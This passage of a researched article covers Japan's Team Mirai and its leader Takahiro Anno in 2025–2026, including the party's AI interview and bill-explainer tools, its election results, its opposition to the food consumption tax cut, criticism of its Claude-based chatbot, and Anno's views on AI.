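Another of the party's tools, Mirai AI Interview, addressed the shallowness of online comments by asking people to explain their views. The party chose a topic and posted a link on social media, and an AI questioned anyone who followed it. In a 40-minute session on 18 October, the AI asked someone who wanted fewer Diet seats why this would bring parliament closer to the popular will. It then asked about cutting only proportional seats. The person did not want to go into such detail and replied that the Diet had to show it was capable of reform.

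By 7 December the tool had conducted more than 8,200 interviews lasting about 5,000 hours, an average of 37 minutes each. Schneier and Sanders found that most conversations were short, so a minority must have been very long or the clock must have kept running while people were away. For the debate on the Diet's size, an AI condensed more than 36,000 messages into 13 findings with links to individual comments. The party publishes each session anonymously, so readers can check whether the AI led people towards an answer. This is a useful safeguard because Team Mirai owes its place in the Diet to proportional representation and so had a stake in what people said about cutting proportional representation seats.

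### Mirai Gikai

Mirai Gikai ("Mirai Diet") opened in October 2025 and received 440,000 views in its first two days, by the party's count. It gives each bill a page with a plain-language summary, its progress through the Diet and links to news coverage. A chatbot answers questions about the bill. The page also shows Team Mirai's position if the party has taken one.

The service also came to collect opinions on bills. Anno told HuffPost Korea in August 2026 that comments from people affected by a bill had led to a question in the Diet, and that the government's answer had changed policy. He did not identify the bill, so it is hard to judge how much the comments contributed, though a question in the Diet does put a minister's answer on the record.

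Anno acknowledged in the same interview that one person can submit many opinions. That person could make a rare view look common, and could use AI to word each submission differently. Anno plans to deal with mass submissions by connecting the service to My Number, the identity check he had already proposed for online discussions. However, some people might be less willing to criticise a bill after proving who they are.

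### The study group and the budget vote

With only one seat, Anno needed allies to change how the Diet worked. On 15 October 2025 he and Masaaki Taira, then digital minister, launched a cross-party study group on AI and democracy, with Audrey Tang as a guest. Taira belonged to the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed Japan for most of the past 70 years. In its founding statement, the group addressed AI opinion polls, deepfakes and mass submissions to public consultations, and set itself a target of the end of 2025 for proposals on how to run the Diet.

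The group finished its proposals in July 2026, by which time 18 lawmakers from seven parties were taking part. Some are very basic, such as having officials send documents by email instead of on paper or by fax, and replacing an old text format on the lower house's website that makes the site harder for AI tools to read. The group also wants electronic petitions, and online attendance for members who cannot come in because of childbirth, illness or caring duties. Online attendance is legally delicate because the constitution requires members to be "present", and a lower house commission had accepted online presence only in emergencies and similar exceptional cases.

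The group also asked that members be allowed to use connected computers and tablets in the main chambers. It noted that 40 of 53 parliamentary chambers in OECD countries already allowed devices in both plenary and committee meetings in 2019. In October 2026 the LDP drafted a plan to allow tablets but limit their communication functions, according to J-CAST ニュース's *安野貴博氏、自民の本会議場タブレット案に「うおおおおお」 7月には超党派で提言* (2026). Anno cheered the news on X. Restricted tablets could replace paper documents, but they might not let members check a minister's claims during a debate.

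In December 2025, Anno voted for the government's supplementary budget of about 18.3 trillion yen, after Team Mirai and the LDP had agreed on policies to promote digitalisation. The governing parties lacked a majority in the upper house, but the budget would have passed without him because the Democratic Party for the People and Komeito also supported it. The LDP may have made the agreement anyway because it wanted his goodwill or had little objection to the policies. In *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It*, Anno told Sanders and Schneier (2026) that the LDP later agreed to start using Mirai Gikai and Marumie as well.

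## Leading a party of twelve lawmakers, 2026

Anno had been Team Mirai's only lawmaker for a little over six months when Japan held a lower house election on 8 February 2026. The party hoped for five seats and won eleven, all through proportional representation. It received 3,813,749 proportional votes, or 6.66% of the total, two and a half times as many as it had received the previous July. With Anno in the upper house, Team Mirai now had twelve lawmakers but only about 2,600 registered members.

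The wider result limited what they could do. The LDP, under Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, rose from 198 seats to 316, as Peter Chai and Charles Crabtree (2026) recount in *The Untold Story of Japan's Election*. That is more than two-thirds of the lower house, enough to override the upper house if it rejects a bill. But in the upper house, the LDP and its coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, were a few seats short of a majority. The government therefore had little need for the 11 newcomers' votes in the lower house, but it was looking for votes in the upper house, where Anno sat.

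### The lost seats in Kinki

Team Mirai won enough votes for 13 seats but lost two of them in Kinki, the region around Osaka and Kyoto, because it had nobody to fill them. On 3 February it emerged that the first candidate on its Kinki list had been a sales manager at alt, an AI company whose executives had been arrested for accounting fraud. The party said nobody had told it about this job. It cancelled the nomination, and the candidate came off the list on 5 February. Having worked at alt does not show that the candidate took part in the fraud, but a party campaigning for transparent accounts would have struggled to defend the nomination three days before the vote.

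The other people on the list were also standing in local constituencies. A candidate who loses a local race can still enter the lower house from the list, but only with at least 10% of the constituency vote, and none of them reached that share. The two seats went to the Japan Innovation Party and the Centrist Reform Alliance, then the main opposition party. One more candidate standing only on the list would have saved a seat. The LDP also ran out of list candidates, but the loss mattered little to a party with 316 seats.

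### The consumption tax

Japan's consumption tax is 10% on most goods and 8% on food. With prices rising, parties from the Communists to the right-wing Sanseito promised to cut the tax on food, and Takaichi said she would speed up discussions of a cut. Team Mirai was the only party to reject a cut outright, according to Chai and Crabtree.

Anno's party argued that cutting the tax was not a sustainable answer to the cost of living. It wanted to lower social insurance contributions, which pay for pensions and health care, and to reduce parents' income tax by 5% for one child, 10% for two and 20% for three. The choice is partly about who benefits. If the food tax fell from 8% to 1%, a household spending 80,000 yen a month on food before tax would save 5,600 yen. A household spending twice as much, which is probably richer, would save twice as much. Lower contributions would help workers, who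 typically pay about 15% of their wages in social insurance. But they would do less for pensioners and people without jobs, who would also save money if the food tax were cut.

Lower contributions also need funding. Team Mirai proposed that patients of all ages should normally pay 30% of their medical costs; many older people now pay less. People on low incomes would get help through refundable tax credits, which pay out even to those who owe no tax. According to The Star, the party's leaders also said that savings from AI could help lower contributions. Charging older patients more would provoke opposition, but the revenue would be much easier to estimate than the savings from AI.

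Most economists seem to have agreed with Anno about the tax. In a survey of 50 economists by Nikkei and the Japan Center for Economic Research, 88% disagreed that abolishing the tax on food would benefit the economy, and nearly half of those disagreed strongly. One reason for caution is Japan's public debt, which is more than 230% of its annual output. But the survey question was about the economy as a whole, and a tax cut that harmed the economy could still help families buy food.

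### Explaining the result

Chai and Crabtree argue that voters who wanted a tax cut had many parties to choose from, while those who opposed one converged on Team Mirai. The timing supports their argument. In July 2025 the LDP still opposed a cut under its previous leader, Shigeru Ishiba, so voters worried about the public finances had a large party to vote for. By February 2026 they no longer did, and Team Mirai's vote had more than doubled even though it had the same leader and much the same message about technology. But Anno was better known by then, so the tax issue probably does not explain the whole increase.

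Tobias Harris, founder of the advisory firm Japan Foresight, offered another explanation, telling the New York Times that the party's problem-solving, "neither left nor right" approach may have attracted voters. Sanders and Schneier argue that Team Mirai replaced the usual contest between left and right with one between "the status quo and the future", and they treat its success as evidence that technology can strengthen democracy.

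Sanders and Schneier also associate the party with young, urban voters. Exit polls support "urban" better than "young", since Team Mirai did particularly well among urban people in their 40s and 50s. People of that age are often near their peak earnings and pay a lot in social insurance, which fits the tax explanation. Their support is also consistent with fatigue with left and right, which middle-aged voters can feel as much as students do.

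Critics cited by Chai and Crabtree say the party's "not left or right" stance is mostly a slogan. They see its programme as a repackaging of late-twentieth-century reforms that combined markets with social policy, and complain that it offers few specifics. This criticism is weak on the consumption tax, where Team Mirai took a position that was risky and unusually clear. It is stronger on other subjects, and some of the evidence for it came from the party's own chatbot.

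### The chatbot and its critics

For the 2026 campaign, the party again used a chatbot to explain its policies and collect suggestions. By late February, the chatbot had received nearly 39,000 questions and almost 6,200 suggestions. That is about one question for every 98 votes, so few of the party's voters can have used it. It may have helped the party more by supporting its claim to do politics differently.

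The program ran on Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic. Critics online worried that information about Japanese voters could leak abroad and that people outside Japan could influence the party's policies. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution" that the company wrote. Some critics therefore called the arrangement "digital colonialism", arguing that lawmakers who rely on Claude can operate only within limits set by a foreign company.

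The worry about dependence is reasonable, since Anthropic can change its model or its terms without asking Team Mirai. But "colonialism" overstates the company's power in this case. The party's staff decided which suggestions to adopt, and a party can replace the model behind a chatbot far more easily than a country can replace its power stations. After the election, conspiracy theories also circulated online that the party's engineers were part of a Chinese influence operation.

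When the party published the chatbot's code on GitHub, readers found a list of "NG words" ("no good" words) on which the chatbot would not give detailed answers. Such a list reduces the risk, already present in 2024, that the chatbot will make up a policy. But people who asked about some controversial subjects got little help in deciding how to vote, and critics, who could see the list only because the code was public, concluded that the party had no clear position on those subjects.

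### Working with both sides

In an April interview for Jiji Press's *Team Mirai to Mull Joining Govt if Requested* (2026), Anno said he would consider joining the government if the LDP asked. He would weigh the gains against the losses, but doubted the gains would be large, because a party with two-thirds of the lower house has little reason to make concessions. He was also sceptical about merging the opposition parties. The Centrist Reform Alliance wanted a two-party system, but Anno preferred several parties that gradually rearrange their alliances.

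Anno set a target of 21 seats in the lower house and 11 in the upper house, the minimum a party needs in each to submit bills on its own. Team Mirai had only 11 lawmakers in the lower house, so for the time being it needed partners for every bill.

Team Mirai worked with both the opposition and the governing coalition. With the Centrist Reform Alliance and the Communists, it submitted a bill for a survey on the effects of making patients pay more for expensive treatment. With Sanseito, it proposed a ban on political donations from companies and other organisations. It also joined opposition parties in boycotting the Diet in protest at how Takaichi's government was running it. But after the coalition added a provision on information technology, Team Mirai agreed to vote for a government bill to create a secondary capital that could take over if a disaster struck Tokyo. Other opposition parties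 opposed the bill, which became law on 24 July.

A lawmaker from the Democratic Party for the People said Team Mirai had little political experience and was "only playing in the hands of the ruling coalition". Jiji Press's *Team Mirai Faces Challenge of How to Confront Takaichi Govt* (2026) reported this accusation just after Team Mirai's first party convention, on 18 July. The party had reaffirmed there that it would decide issue by issue whom to work with. It also decided to limit its number of candidates in the spring 2027 local elections and to build a record of joint bills first.

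Anno's few votes can matter. By late November the coalition had 119 upper house members and needed 123 votes if almost everyone voted. The two members of Team Mirai's parliamentary group, which is also open to independents, and the two from the small Conservative Party would have brought it to exactly 123, so the coalition had good reason to seek Anno's support. A technology provision in someone else's bill is a fairly small gain in return for his votes, but a party this size can rarely get a larger one.

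Takaichi reshuffled her cabinet on 17 September. According to J-CAST ニュース, when a reporter asked Anno whether he had received an offer, he said nobody had called and his answer would have depended on the offer. That month Aoi Furukawa became Team Mirai's secretary-general, in charge of running the party. Furukawa, a former Silicon Valley engineer in his mid-thirties, had entered the lower house in February and said he saw parallels between writing code and writing laws. The heads of the party's software development and broad listening are not lawmakers.

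In the autumn Team Mirai published its internal goals, using a method common in technology companies called OKR, or "objectives and key results". The method pairs each objective with measurable results that would show progress towards it. Of the 77 key results that the party's departments had set for October to December, four were complete and 44 on track by 30 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *チームみらいが党の目標「OKR」を公開 10〜12月期の77項目、「達成」4件・「順調」44件* (2026). The twelve lawmakers' offices had set another 97. Because the party chose these targets and assesses its own progress, the totals are weak evidence of how well it is doing, but they let voters see where it admits to falling behind.

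### Proportional seats

In late October, negotiators from the LDP, the Japan Innovation Party and the Democratic Party for the People agreed on a plan to remove 31 of the lower house's 176 proportional seats. The plan would also switch to a modified Sainte-Laguë method of allocating seats, which brings parties' shares of seats closer to their shares of votes.

Suppose three parties win 100,000, 60,000 and 24,000 votes in a contest for six seats. Officials now divide each party's votes by one, two, three and so on, and award the seats to the highest results. The six highest are 100,000, 60,000, 50,000, 33,333, 30,000 and 25,000, so the smallest party wins nothing. The modified method usually divides by 1.4, 3, 5 and so on. The six highest results are then 71,429, 42,857, 33,333, 20,000, 20,000 and 17,143, and the smallest party wins the last seat.

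J-CAST ニュース's *「新人や新しい政党が出てきにくくなる」安野貴博氏、比例31削減に反対* (2026) reported that Anno liked the new method but opposed the plan. He said that cutting only proportional seats would make it harder for newcomers and new parties to emerge. The average region would have about 13 seats instead of 16, so a party would generally need a larger share of the vote to win one. His party again had a stake, but his argument also applies to future parties.

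### The food tax and the censure vote

Anno's main disagreement with the government remained the consumption tax. In a television interview broadcast on 26 July, he urged Takaichi to abandon the cut. He conceded that keeping an election promise is one way to take responsibility, but said a prime minister must also put people's livelihoods first. Days later, Takaichi announced that the rate on food would fall to 1% in April 2027 and return to 8% after two years. According to News On Japan's *Takaichi Announces 1% Food Consumption Tax From April 2027*, she promised to fund the cut without issuing deficit-financing bonds.

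The lower house passed the bill on 6 November. The government had still not explained how it would fund the tax cut, and Ishiba walked out before the vote. Xinhua's *Japan's ruling bloc pushes tax cut bill through lower house amid criticism* (2026) lists Komeito and the Democratic Party for the People among the opponents but does not give Team Mirai's vote. The bill also included a payment to ease the burden on workers, which was closer to Anno's proposal than the tax cut was.

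A scandal then held up the bill in the upper house. Education minister Yoshihiro Seki had invited senior officials to give presentations at fundraising parties where guests paid 90,000 yen each. He told the Diet that this had happened twice, then disclosed three more cases. Six opposition parties agreed to boycott debate on the tax bill and submit a censure motion against him, as Japan Today's *6 opposition parties to submit motion to censure scandal-hit education minister* reported. Such a motion has no legal force, but ministers have resigned after losing one.

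Team Mirai was not among the groups that submitted the motion on 26 November, but both members of its upper house group voted for it the next day. It failed by 124 votes to 120, three short of passing, according to 日本時事新聞's *関文科相の問責決議案を否決 参院、賛成120・反対124の4票差* (2026). The vote counts against the accusation that Anno just serves the coalition, because he opposed the government when it badly needed support. But it was less of a sacrifice than a vote on one of his own policies might have been, since a party that campaigns for clean political money could not easily have defended Seki.

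Jiji Press's *FOCUS* (2026) reported that on 28 November the tax bill was still waiting in the upper house, and the session was due to end on 12 December. The coalition could override a rejection with its two-thirds majority in the lower house. But if the upper house did not vote, the lower house would have to wait until 60 days after sending the bill before it could treat the delay as a rejection. That wait would run into January, so unless the session was extended, delay could give Anno the result he had asked Takaichi for in July.

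### What Anno says about AI

"AI is like fire," Anno told the New York Times in February. "Everything will be changed." In the July television interview, he said that AI's effects could equal or exceed those of the Industrial Revolution, and that the world was only at the beginning. His reason was that "we have become able to procure thinking intelligence cheaply," according to News On Japan's *AI Will Change the Way Countries Are Run, Says Mirai Leader*. He expected this to change the nature of the state and affect policy in many fields.

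The argument is plausible because governments ration a lot of work that requires thought. Besides sorting public comments, officials could use AI to find people who qualify for a benefit but have not applied. Team Mirai proposes "push-style" administration, in which the government identifies people who need support and delivers it without waiting for them to apply. AI alone would not be enough for this, because local governments would also have to share much more data about residents.

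Anno's claim that Japanese people do not fear AI is weaker. He added that "we're used to doing things with AI", but Japan lags behind the United States and China in adopting it. In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, Japan came second from bottom in public trust that the government can regulate AI responsibly. People may distrust regulators without fearing AI, but for a party that wants the government to use far more AI, that distrust could be as big an obstacle as fear.

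Anno is less reassuring about cyberattacks, for which inexpensive AI reasoning is also useful. When Toyo Keizai Online (2026) interviewed him in October, attacks on Japanese companies, local governments and infrastructure had grown more serious since late September. He warned that the worst effects of new AI models were still to come. He wanted public bodies to pay highly skilled security specialists better, as they can usually earn more in business. He also said that Japan restricts ethical hackers, who look for weaknesses in order to get them fixed, far more than other countries do. Probing someone else's system without permission can break Japanese law even if the hacker only wants to warn the owner, a restriction ignored by criminals who use AI to find the same weakness.
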